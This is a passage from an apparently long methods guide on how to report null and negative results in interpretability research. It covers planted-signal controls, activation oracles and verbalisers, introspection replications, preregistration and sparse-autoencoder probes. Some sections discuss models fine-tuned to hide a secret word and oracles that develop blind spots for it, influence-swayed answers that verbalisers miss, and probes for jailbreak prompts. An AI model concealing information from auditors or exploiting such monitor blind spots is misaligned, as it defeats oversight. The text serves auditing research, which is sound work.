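Testing the procedure on one obvious case shows only that it can find an obvious signal. To learn its limits, she can plant signals of known strength. She collects activations from neutral texts, picks a random half and adds $\alpha v$ to each activation in that half, where $v$ is a fixed direction. Then she runs her whole procedure, including any search over layers, and records whether it finds a difference. She repeats this with many random halves at each value of $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is zero, the procedure should report a difference only at the false-positive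 rate she chose. The smallest planted effect it finds in, say, 80% of repeats is its smallest detectable effect.

The table gives approximate detection rates for the simplest version, in which a fixed probe is tested once at the 5% level. It measures the planted signal's strength by the AUROC the signal would produce with unlimited test data. For example, adding one standard deviation along $v$ gives an AUROC of 0.76 if the activations are normally distributed in that direction.

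| AUROC of the planted signal | Detected with 10 of each | Detected with 200 of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.55 | 10% | 53% |
| 0.60 | 18% | 97% |
| 0.70 | 44% | over 99% |
| 0.80 | 79% | over 99% |

With ten examples of each class, the smallest detectable effect is an AUROC of about 0.80, so a null result rules out only strong signals. With 200 of each, the smallest detectable effect is about 0.57. Fitting the probe on limited data or searching over many layers would raise both thresholds, so the control has to include those steps.

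A planted vector is easier to find than a natural signal because it is identical in every example and sits exactly where the researcher looks. A natural signal may vary between texts or spread over several tokens. The "pirate" experiment also suggested that oracles read an added vector more easily than a state the model produced itself. A null result therefore can't be trusted if the procedure also misses a planted vector, but a procedure that finds the planted vector could still miss a natural signal of the same strength.

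The people or models that grade a verbaliser's text need a positive control too. Sood asked two models opinion questions with and without an influence, such as a sentence about what most people chose, and counted an answer as swayed if it moved to the suggested option. A language-model judge then had to pick which of two NLA descriptions came from a swayed answer. It did well when Sood added a sentence naming the influence. But when Sood planted a word in every swayed description and in none of the others, the judge picked correctly in 43.0% of pairs for the Qwen model and 70.5% for the Gemma model, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

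The test may be a little unfair, because a judge looking for signs of influence has no obvious reason to treat a stray word as significant. But a word-count classifier trained on labelled descriptions would have found the word immediately, and Sood switched to one for the remaining experiments. A description may still contain signs of influence when a judge reports none.

### Information that the verbaliser leaves out

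When Sood replaced the judge with a classifier, the NLA text revealed a lot about the models, but not whether the influence had worked. In the survey-question tests, the text predicted which answer the model gave with an AUROC of at least 0.98. For the influence about what most people chose, it predicted whether the Qwen model was swayed with an AUROC of only 0.577, about the same as the model's answer alone (0.579). A linear probe on the activations that the NLA had received reached 0.859.

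The high score on the models' answers is a positive control because it shows that the text can carry information and the classifier can detect it. The probe shows that the missing information was available. Together, these results place the failure in the NLA. The evidence is weaker for another influence, a short biography with a stated preference, where the probe scored 0.683, the NLA text 0.601 and the answer alone 0.616.

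Sood suspects that NLA training never rewarded the missing information. In a separate test with 200 sycophancy prompts per model, adding a true sentence about whether the influence had worked helped the reconstructor no more than adding a false one. That result fits Sood's suspicion, but the reconstructor might have used the information if the sentence had been worded differently.

In the secret-word study described earlier, Bersia and Gaintseva (July 2026) found that oracles trained on a model hiding a word became worse at naming that word, for all five words they tried. The table shows where the secret word ranked among all the tokens the oracle could output, judged from the oracle's internal state near its last layer, where 1 is the best rank. It covers models trained to give helpful hints, at the moment they gave one.

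| Secret word | Oracle trained on the original model | Oracles trained on models hiding another word | Oracle trained on a model hiding this word |
|---|---|---|---|
| book | 1 | 1–34 | 97 |
| flag | 1 | 1–13 | 247 |
| leaf | 3 | 15–367 | 8,788 |
| moon | 1 | 1–29 | 267 |
| wave | 2 | 7–48 | 252 |

General damage from the training can't explain this pattern, because the oracle trained on "leaf" still ranked "moon" 29th. Bersia and Gaintseva also fine-tuned a model to hide both "leaf" and "moon". The "leaf" oracle gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. The blind spot therefore depended on the oracle's training, not on the model it was reading.

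They then tested whether a linear probe could still decode the concept. In the same late layer of the "leaf" oracle, the probe identified the word the target model was hiding with 93.0% accuracy, compared with 94.3% in the oracle trained on the original model. Guessing among the five words would give 20%.

This check has a flaw, which Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge for their probes on the target models. Activations from the same fine-tuned copy appeared in both the training and test data, so a probe could succeed by recognising the copy without detecting the word. The probes inside the oracles appear to have the same flaw. But two other results make it unlikely that the word was missing from the activations. The oracle trained on the original model could usually name the word from them. And when the researchers removed the failing oracles' fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 only, the secret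 word's probability rose again, which would be very unlikely if no information about the word had reached those layers.

The reason for the blind spot is less clear. The oracle may have learned to ignore the secret word, because the activations it trained on probably all carried a trace of the word and the training questions had nothing to do with it. The evidence comes from one model family, five words and an artificial game, but it matters for audits because a team that suspects a model of hiding something might naturally train an oracle on that model. An oracle trained on a version from before the suspected behaviour would be a useful second check.

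### Can an oracle show when it has failed?

If an oracle's wrong answers came with low confidence, a researcher could treat them as missing answers. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* compared ways to obtain a confidence score for four oracles playing the secret-word game, with 6,000 samples per method and oracle. One method asked the oracle the same question twenty times, with some randomness, and used the share of answers that agreed. Another asked the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. In the third column of the table, the oracle had to choose among the 20 candidate words, and its confidence was the probability it gave to its choice. The scores are AUROCs for telling right answers from wrong ones.

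| Target model | Agreement across 20 answers | Stated number | Choice from a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.96 |

Agreement separated right answers from wrong ones on all four models, but the oracles' stated confidence was useless for this. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong.

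The oracles also picked secret words from the list that they had failed to name in free text. For Gemma-2-9B, accuracy rose from 22% with free text to 59% with the list. Part of that gain comes from ruling out impossible answers, since most of the oracle's wrong free-text answers were "secret", "password", "yes" or blank, none of which was a candidate. But even when none of the twenty sampled free-text answers contained the secret word, the oracles chose it from the list about a quarter of the time, compared with the 5% expected from guessing among 20 words. An oracle can therefore extract information and still produce a null result in free text.

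An auditor looking for an unknown objective cannot supply a list, so agreement is the more practical measure. But agreement would probably not have exposed the blind spots that Bersia and Gaintseva found, because their failing oracles often gave a high probability to the wrong word. All four oracles in the calibration study were trained with the same recipe, so the numbers may not apply to newer ones.

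### Looking for unspoken steps in mathematics

Researchers know what the activations should contain in the secret-word game, but they usually don't when a model solves a problem without writing down its steps. *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought*, an online post, tested whether the public NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B reveal such steps. The models had to answer about 900 school competition problems without writing anything first. The NLAs described the activation at the last token before the answer, and language-model graders checked these descriptions for the method, intermediate values and a coherent route to the answer.

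The table covers the 123 easiest problems. Gemma and Llama each got 45 right, and the Qwen NLA did much worse.

| NLA text | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the model's answer | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| Singles out that answer | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| Hints at reasoning that could lead to it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
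| Resembles a chain of reasoning | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

In one of the best cases, Gemma had to find the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), and the NLA text contained the formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer 2. Such cases were rare. With 45 right answers, the 95% interval for the 16% in the last row runs from 6.5% to 29.5%, so even at the upper end, most of the steps are unreported.

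The post treats this as evidence that the NLAs don't reliably reveal reasoning, which is a fair negative result about the tools. It is much weaker evidence about the models, because nobody knows whether they went through any steps that an NLA could have reported. A model may have remembered or guessed an answer instead.

The NLA reads a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, and the steps may also occur after that layer. Linear probes trained on limited data predicted the first token of Gemma's answer about 80% of the time at the last layer. At the NLA's layer, they did no better than always guessing "1", which was right 35% of the time. Yet the NLA text mentioned 84% of Gemma's right answers. Either the probes had too little data to find the answer at that layer, or the NLA recovered the problem from the activation and computed the answer itself.

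Another possibility is that the NLAs are too imprecise. The post varied the price in a problem about how many cans of soup a dollar buys. For all three models, the average activation across the variants was closer to each individual activation than the NLA's reconstruction was. The reconstruction error was therefore larger than the differences between the variants, although Gemma's NLA still tracked those differences to some extent.

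The partial successes are also open to doubt. Claude Sonnet 4.6, given only the problem statements, wrote imitation NLA descriptions, and the best of ten imitations allowed as accurate a reconstruction as the real description. The post also reports an experiment in which apparent mistakes were edited out of the NLA text for 65 problems and the difference was used to steer Gemma. This corrected 11 of its answers, but a vector from another problem, chosen at random, corrected 10. Almost any vector of that size seems to have had a similar chance of correcting a wrong answer.

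A positive control would help to separate these explanations. Researchers could choose problems where patching has already shown that the model computes a particular intermediate value at the NLA's layer and uses it to answer. If the NLA never mentioned that value, that would be a failure of the NLA.

### A failed replication on Llama 3.1 405B

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named an injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best setting. A replication posted online in 2026 used Llama 3.1 405B, the largest openly available Llama model. A trial succeeded only if the model noticed the injection before the concept appeared in its answer, named the concept, and stayed coherent. None of the 400 trials with an injection succeeded, and neither did any of the 80 without one.

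The true success rate can be above zero even if no trial succeeds. If the true rate is $r$, the chance of no success in $n$ independent trials is $(1-r)^n$, which falls to 5% when $r$ is about $3/n$. For 400 trials, the upper limit at 95% confidence is therefore about 0.75%. But the trials used only two concepts, "love" and "all caps", at five injection strengths, mostly at layer 84 of 126. Repeating a trial with the same concept gives little information about other concepts, so the 0.75% limit applies only to those settings.

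Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested the same model with 821 concepts injected at a range of layers. At layer 30, about a quarter of the way up, Llama reported an injection in 31.7% of coherent answers and named the right concept in 12.9%. It never reported an injection in 50 trials without one. At layer 80, the closest layer they tested to the replication's main one, it named the right concept in only 0.7% of coherent answers. At that rate, 400 independent trials would produce no successes about 6% of the time. The chance is higher for the replication because it counted incoherent answers as failures. The two studies therefore conflict much less than the gap between the replication's 0% and the 12.9% at layer 30 suggests.

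Besides the difference in layer, the replication used a compressed version of Llama. Its author warns that the compression, the injection software or the choice of concepts might explain the null result. Lederman and Mahowald's percentages also leave out incoherent answers, which strong injections often caused, so their rates over all trials are lower.

The replication's tentative conclusion is that the ability depends on how Anthropic trains its models. The null result is evidence against the claim that any sufficiently large assistant model will succeed under roughly these conditions. It can't show that Llama never detects an injection, because the study didn't test the layers where Lederman and Mahowald found most of their detections.

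Requiring all four conditions at once also hides which one failed. Lederman and Mahowald scored noticing and naming separately and found that Llama often noticed an injection but named the wrong concept. "Apple" was its most common wrong guess, making up 21.3% of wrong guesses. They argue that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is, and that correct names come from the injected vector pushing the model to mention the concept. If they are right, a test that requires the right name will miss most detections.

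However, the detections need their own control. Lederman and Mahowald asked the model whether another model had received an injection, a question it should always answer "no". At many layers, injections produced "yes" as often for this question as for the original one. Most of these controls used a Qwen model, which still answered "yes" more often to the original question at the better layers.

A null result can also come from the prompt, and the same kind of prompt can affect models differently. *Latent Introspection* found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters almost always denied an injection. When the researchers gave it accurate information about how AI introspection might work, its sensitivity rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. On a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, a document with similar information lowered accuracy from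 75.2% to 37.9%.

Both *Latent Introspection* and Lederman and Mahowald also studied models that denied an injection, by converting activations from their intermediate layers into predictions for the next word. "Yes" became much more likely in those layers before falling again in the last layers, which suggests that the models detected the injection and then suppressed the report. *Introspection or entropy* offers a less interesting explanation. In 14 open models, it traced such shifts to how confident the model already was in "yes" or "no" before the injection. Lederman and Mahowald tested whether injections make "yes" more likely on every question by asking ordinary questions whose answer was clearly no. The injections made "yes" less likely on these questions, so a general push towards "yes" can't explain their result, but a push specific to questions about injected thoughts still could.

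## How should null and negative results be reported?

To judge a null result, such as a probe score of 0.52, a reader needs the researcher to disclose how many layers she tried, how strong a signal had to be for the test to detect it, and whether she decided what would count as failure before or after seeing the score. Preregistration settles the last point. Before getting any results, the researcher writes down the question, the measurements and the rules for interpreting them, and deposits the dated document in a public registry or repository.

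For a positive result, the document shows how widely a researcher searched. With a null result, she may instead be tempted to choose the smallest effect of interest to suit the interval she got, or to decide that a disappointing test must have been faulty and run it again.

### A plan for one study

Suppose a team wants a verbaliser that warns auditors when a model is about to back down. Model M, a hypothetical model with 32 layers, often answers a trivia question correctly and then abandons the answer when the user objects. Before the team trains an NLA, a researcher tests whether M's activations predict that it will abandon its answer, using activations from before the user objects. She labels each conversation by continuing it and recording whether M changes its answer.

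| Part of the plan | What she writes down |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The activations on a correct answer carry information about whether M will abandon it |
| Primary measure | AUROC of a linear probe on 800 test questions, 400 with each outcome, about people and places absent from the training data |
| Search space | Every fourth layer from 4 to 32, using either the answer's last token or the average over its tokens (16 settings) |
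| Controls | Shuffled labels with the whole search repeated, a text-only classifier and a planted signal |
| Smallest effect of interest | An AUROC of 0.60, or 0.40 in the reverse direction |

The plan also says what the team will do next. She applies the first row that fits.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The procedure finds the planted signal in fewer than 80% of trials | Repair the test and conclude nothing about M |
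| The best setting beats 95% of the shuffled searches and scores at least 0.60 again on reserved questions | Build the verbaliser on that layer |
| All sixteen 90% intervals lie between 0.40 and 0.60 | Stop |
| Anything else | Report the study as inconclusive, and write a new plan before collecting more data |

She can claim a signal if any one of the 16 settings succeeds, so she has to repeat the search when computing the null distribution. To claim that no setting has a useful signal, she needs every setting's interval to pass the equivalence test. This requires no correction for searching, but it requires more data. With 200 test questions for each outcome, a setting with no signal would pass about 93% of the time, but 16 independent settings with no signal would all pass only 32% of the time. With 400 for each outcome, all 16 would pass about 98% of the time.

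She runs the planted test before she scores the real labels, so that the real result can't influence any repairs. She plants the signal at one randomly chosen setting, where a probe given its direction would score 0.70. With 2,000 training questions, her procedure finds the signal in only 47% of trials. Under the plan, a rate this low requires her to repair the test, so she increases the training set to 8,000 questions and records the change with its date and reason. With the larger set, the detection rate rises to 96%.

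She couldn't have found this problem from the intervals alone, because they only bound what her fitted probe would score on more test questions. A probe trained on too little data can point in nearly the wrong direction and score close to 0.5, even though a better-trained probe could separate the same activations.

### Changes and later additions

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), a study of which internal information leads models to refuse harmful requests, fixed a decision margin of 0.05 before computing any of the directions it planned to compare. It also named the null as the more publishable outcome, which gave the researchers less reason to hope for a positive result. Later changes were committed to a public repository as dated amendments before the results were recomputed.

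*Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a model's training, lists every registered prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable. A prediction is unscoreable if a check on the instrument or the intervention fails. An unscoreable result is the "repair the test" outcome in the plan for Model M. The researchers also set aside three training seeds for replication and left those models unexamined.

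Researchers differ on how severely to treat a departure from the plan. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) downgraded every claim in the affected study to "descriptive only" because of one recorded deviation. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark for medical omissions by language models, instead includes a table that lists the registered test, the test as run and the deviation side by side. For one hypothesis, the researchers had planned to exclude empty responses and average the scores within each scenario, but they scored individual responses and gave GPT-5.2's empty ones a 4. The table shows that five of six models pass under the registered test and GPT-5.2 does not (p = 0.08). This is more useful than a blanket downgrade because readers can see which result the change might affect.

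Analyses that the researcher thinks of later belong in the report under their own heading, along with how many she tried. Suppose she divides the 800 test questions into ten subjects of 80 questions each and finds an AUROC of 0.64 for geography. Chance alone would produce at least one subject that high in about 15% of such studies, even without counting the 16 settings. She can report the geography result as a hypothesis to test on new questions, but it doesn't change the decision to stop.

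Preregistration doesn't fix a weak control. In the knowledge-extraction study, all 13 programming idioms passed a standard fixed in advance, but the finding disappeared once the random search was as wide as the real one. Preregistration also suits some kinds of work better than others. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026), a preregistered null about speech transcription, notes that researchers still debate how well the practice fits exploratory work. For example, nobody could have registered the hypothesis about Russian speakers before reading the NLA's text. A sensible compromise is to explore freely and then fix the procedure before applying it to new material, as the deception-probe study did with a third model.

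### What readers need

Two existing sets of reporting rules cover much of what a probing study should disclose. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews that had found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. They also re-examined research on predicting civil wars, where every paper they reviewed that claimed complex machine-learning models outperformed logistic regression failed to reproduce because of leakage. An earlier version, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), adds that nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers.

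One proposed remedy for leakage is a "model info sheet", in which researchers answer 21 questions and argue that each of eight types of leakage is absent. One type is a feature that the model shouldn't have, such as a record of blood-pressure drugs in a model that predicts high blood pressure. A researcher can delete that column from patient records, but she can't delete the word "incorrectly" from an activation in the same way, because information about it may be spread over thousands of numbers. Instead, she has to remove the word from the text and run the model again, or measure how much a text-only reader can achieve with the word.

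The other set is *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), a 32-item checklist agreed on by 19 researchers from several disciplines. It covers studies that use a machine-learning model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. This includes probing studies, since they use a probe's score as evidence about another model. A study of whether a verbaliser works is closer to methods research, which the checklist mostly leaves out. Several items need adapting for use with activations.

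| What the checklist asks for | What to report for activations |
|---|---|
| Population that the claim covers | The kinds of text, and also the models and training checkpoints |
| Outcome variable | What the label records, and why the model's internal state should match it |
| Sample size | Separate counts of tokens, texts, and distinct people or questions |
| Method for selecting the reported model | Every layer, token rule and type of probe tried, with all their scores |
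| Appropriate baselines | Shuffled labels and a text-only reader, plus empty and swapped activations for a verbaliser |
| Uncertainty | Which sources of variation the intervals include, such as texts, seeds or sampled descriptions |
| Data and code | The exact model version, numerical precision and prompt format, with the activations or a script that regenerates them |

The row on uncertainty is easy to neglect. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a study of similarity between models, states that its intervals account for the choice of vision models but not for the sampling of test inputs. It also lists every preregistered prediction that failed. Data and code should appear with the report, because promises to share them are unreliable. Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues cite a survey of 1,792 papers that offered data on request. For 93% of them, the data was not supplied.

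The checklist mostly guards against scores that are too high and has no item for a positive control or a smallest effect of interest. A null result needs evidence that the test could have detected the signal, so the report should give the detection rate for planted signals and the score on a natural case known to contain the effect. It should also include evidence that the experiment did what the researcher intended. The transcription study, for example, added an audit to establish that its manipulation had taken place. For steering, the equivalent is a check that the software added the vector at the right layer and token.

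*Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) found no effect of a theory's written format on the programs that language models build from it. The paper rules out two measurement faults that could have produced the null result and names a third that it could not rule out, so the next team knows what to test.

Examples of failures help too, especially with verbalisers, because a score doesn't show whether the text was vague, repetitive or confidently wrong. The researcher should draw them at random and say so. If she picks the most absurd outputs, readers will remember those and overestimate how bad the tool is.

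### From the results to the abstract

In the study of Model M, the 16 scores range from 0.47 to 0.54, and the intervals together span 0.44 to 0.57. The text-only classifier scores 0.53, so the wording of the answers doesn't predict the outcome well either. The plan says to stop. An overclaiming summary would be:

> Model M does not represent whether it is about to back down.

This covers every layer, every token and every form in which M could store the information, and it denies even a very small effect. The study tested far less than that. A supported version is:

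> Linear probes at eight layers of Model M did not usefully predict whether the model would back down on trivia questions, and the 90% intervals exclude an AUROC of 0.60 or higher.

The abstract can then add the information that lets a reader judge the null:

> Linear probes on the activations of Model M did not usefully predict whether it would abandon a correct trivia answer when a user objected. Probes at eight of its 32 layers, with two token choices per layer, had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.54 on 800 new questions. The 90% intervals for all sixteen probes excluded 0.60, the smallest AUROC the preregistered plan treated as useful. The procedure found planted signals with an ideal AUROC of 0.70 in 96% of trials, up from 47% before a dated amendment enlarged the training set. The study did not test nonlinear probes, the remaining layers or other kinds of question. The team will not train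 a verbaliser for this purpose on these layers.

The last sentence is a decision about resources, and it could be right even if M does store the information somewhere else.

### Google DeepMind's sparse autoencoder report

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published informal research notes reporting negative results for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the networks that break activations into features. Their team and much of the field had put a lot of work into SAEs, but nobody could check directly whether SAEs find a language model's true features, because nobody knows what those features are. The researchers therefore chose a practical task with a measurable result, which was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts disguised by jailbreaks (wordings designed to get around a model's safety training).

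They expected a probe that used only a few SAE features to ignore accidental cues, and so to generalise better to unfamiliar jailbreaks than an ordinary linear probe. They trained both kinds of probe on activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B for 4,046 prompts, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets. The test prompts included new jailbreaks and some harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a harmful text in capitals.

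The ordinary probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on new ones. Probes that used a single SAE feature couldn't even fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones, which was the opposite of the prediction.

The team checked whether its SAEs were to blame. They had not been trained on the model's own chat replies, and further training on such data closed only about half the gap. The team also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations. These probes scored about 0.002 AUROC lower than probes on the real activations on familiar test prompts and 0.048 lower on the new ones, apparently because the SAEs discarded some relevant information.

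They also disclosed a point in the SAEs' favour. The team had used one SAE feature to discover that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, and they cleaned the data before the comparison. Otherwise, the ordinary probe might have learned this accidental cue. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results on such problems with simpler methods.

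Smith and colleagues gave basic SAE research a lower priority and turned to comparing models before and after training, studying models trained to deceive, and interpreting reasoning models. They kept SAEs as a tool for exploring data and unexplained behaviour, and recommended linear probes as a way to monitor models that takes little compute. They stressed that no single negative result should change anyone's mind much. They also based their decision on other groups' disappointing results with probing, steering and removing knowledge from models.

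This report of a negative result does many things well. It names the model, layer and data, describes attempts to repair the tool, and offers several explanations without choosing between them. For instance, harmful intent may not be a simple combination of features, or the SAEs may have learned the right features badly. However, its tables of scores give no intervals, and the ordinary probe scored 0.999, which left the SAEs almost no room to do better.

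Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, gave the sharpest reply, arguing that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better to new data. He saw the experiment as a test of whether classifiers generalise better when they use only a few understandable concepts, which isn't a claim about SAEs. Another reader pointed out that SAE features contain less information than the activations, so a probe on them starts at a disadvantage, and suggested predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it would refuse.

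A member of the team answered that harmful intent is a task people care about, and that a large gap still counts against SAEs. The same person admitted that announcing an overall change of mind alongside an experiment was awkward, since the experiment was only one reason for the change. Marks accepted that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate account of a model's features probably should revise their views substantially.

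Marks's objection is persuasive for the probes that used a few features. It doesn't explain the loss on rebuilt activations, because those probes could use everything the SAE preserved, so that smaller result is the better evidence about SAEs themselves. Korznikov and colleagues later tested SAEs more directly, on artificial data with known features, and most designs recovered few of those features.

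### Publishing early

Smith and colleagues didn't think their notes were a good fit for a paper, so they posted them informally. If they had waited until they had a paper, other teams might have spent months repeating the same failures. Negative results for SAEs on practical tasks were already scarce, as *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* remarks. Informal posts also allow quick replies, and the exchange with Marks clarified what the experiment had tested.

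Early results can be too optimistic as well as too pessimistic. Kantamneni and colleagues posted preliminary findings a few months before their paper. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe the later results as "substantially more negative" and explain that they repeatedly saw an apparent advantage for SAEs disappear when they found a stronger baseline. They still limit the conclusion of their paper, noting that SAEs may be useful for other tasks.

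Readers are more likely to misread a negative result when a small study of one released tool sounds like a judgement of the whole method. The post *Current activation oracles are hard to use* tested oracles for two Qwen3 models, in one case with only ten responses of each kind. The word "current" limits the claim, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that activation oracles don't work. Bauer and colleagues later got better results from the original oracle by using its score for "Yes" instead of its final answer, and from new oracles by changing the training recipe. A team that had abandoned oracles because of the title would have rejected the method because of one training recipe and one way of reading the answers.

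The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, states its negative conclusion more carefully. It limits the conclusion to the released oracles as general-purpose safety tools, lists narrower tasks on which they succeeded, and says the limitations look fixable. An informal post could include the same qualifications, since they take only two sentences.

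A mistaken negative verdict can also be harder to correct than a mistaken positive one, because people who adopt a tool will eventually run into its failures, whereas an abandoned method gets few further tests. Researchers should therefore limit the claim, but still post the result without delay. The title should name the tool and version, and the opening should give the number of cases. When later work changes the conclusion, the researchers should link to it from the original post, because people will go on citing the original. They should not judge the whole method until several tools, trained in different ways, have failed on tasks where a positive control shows that the information was available.
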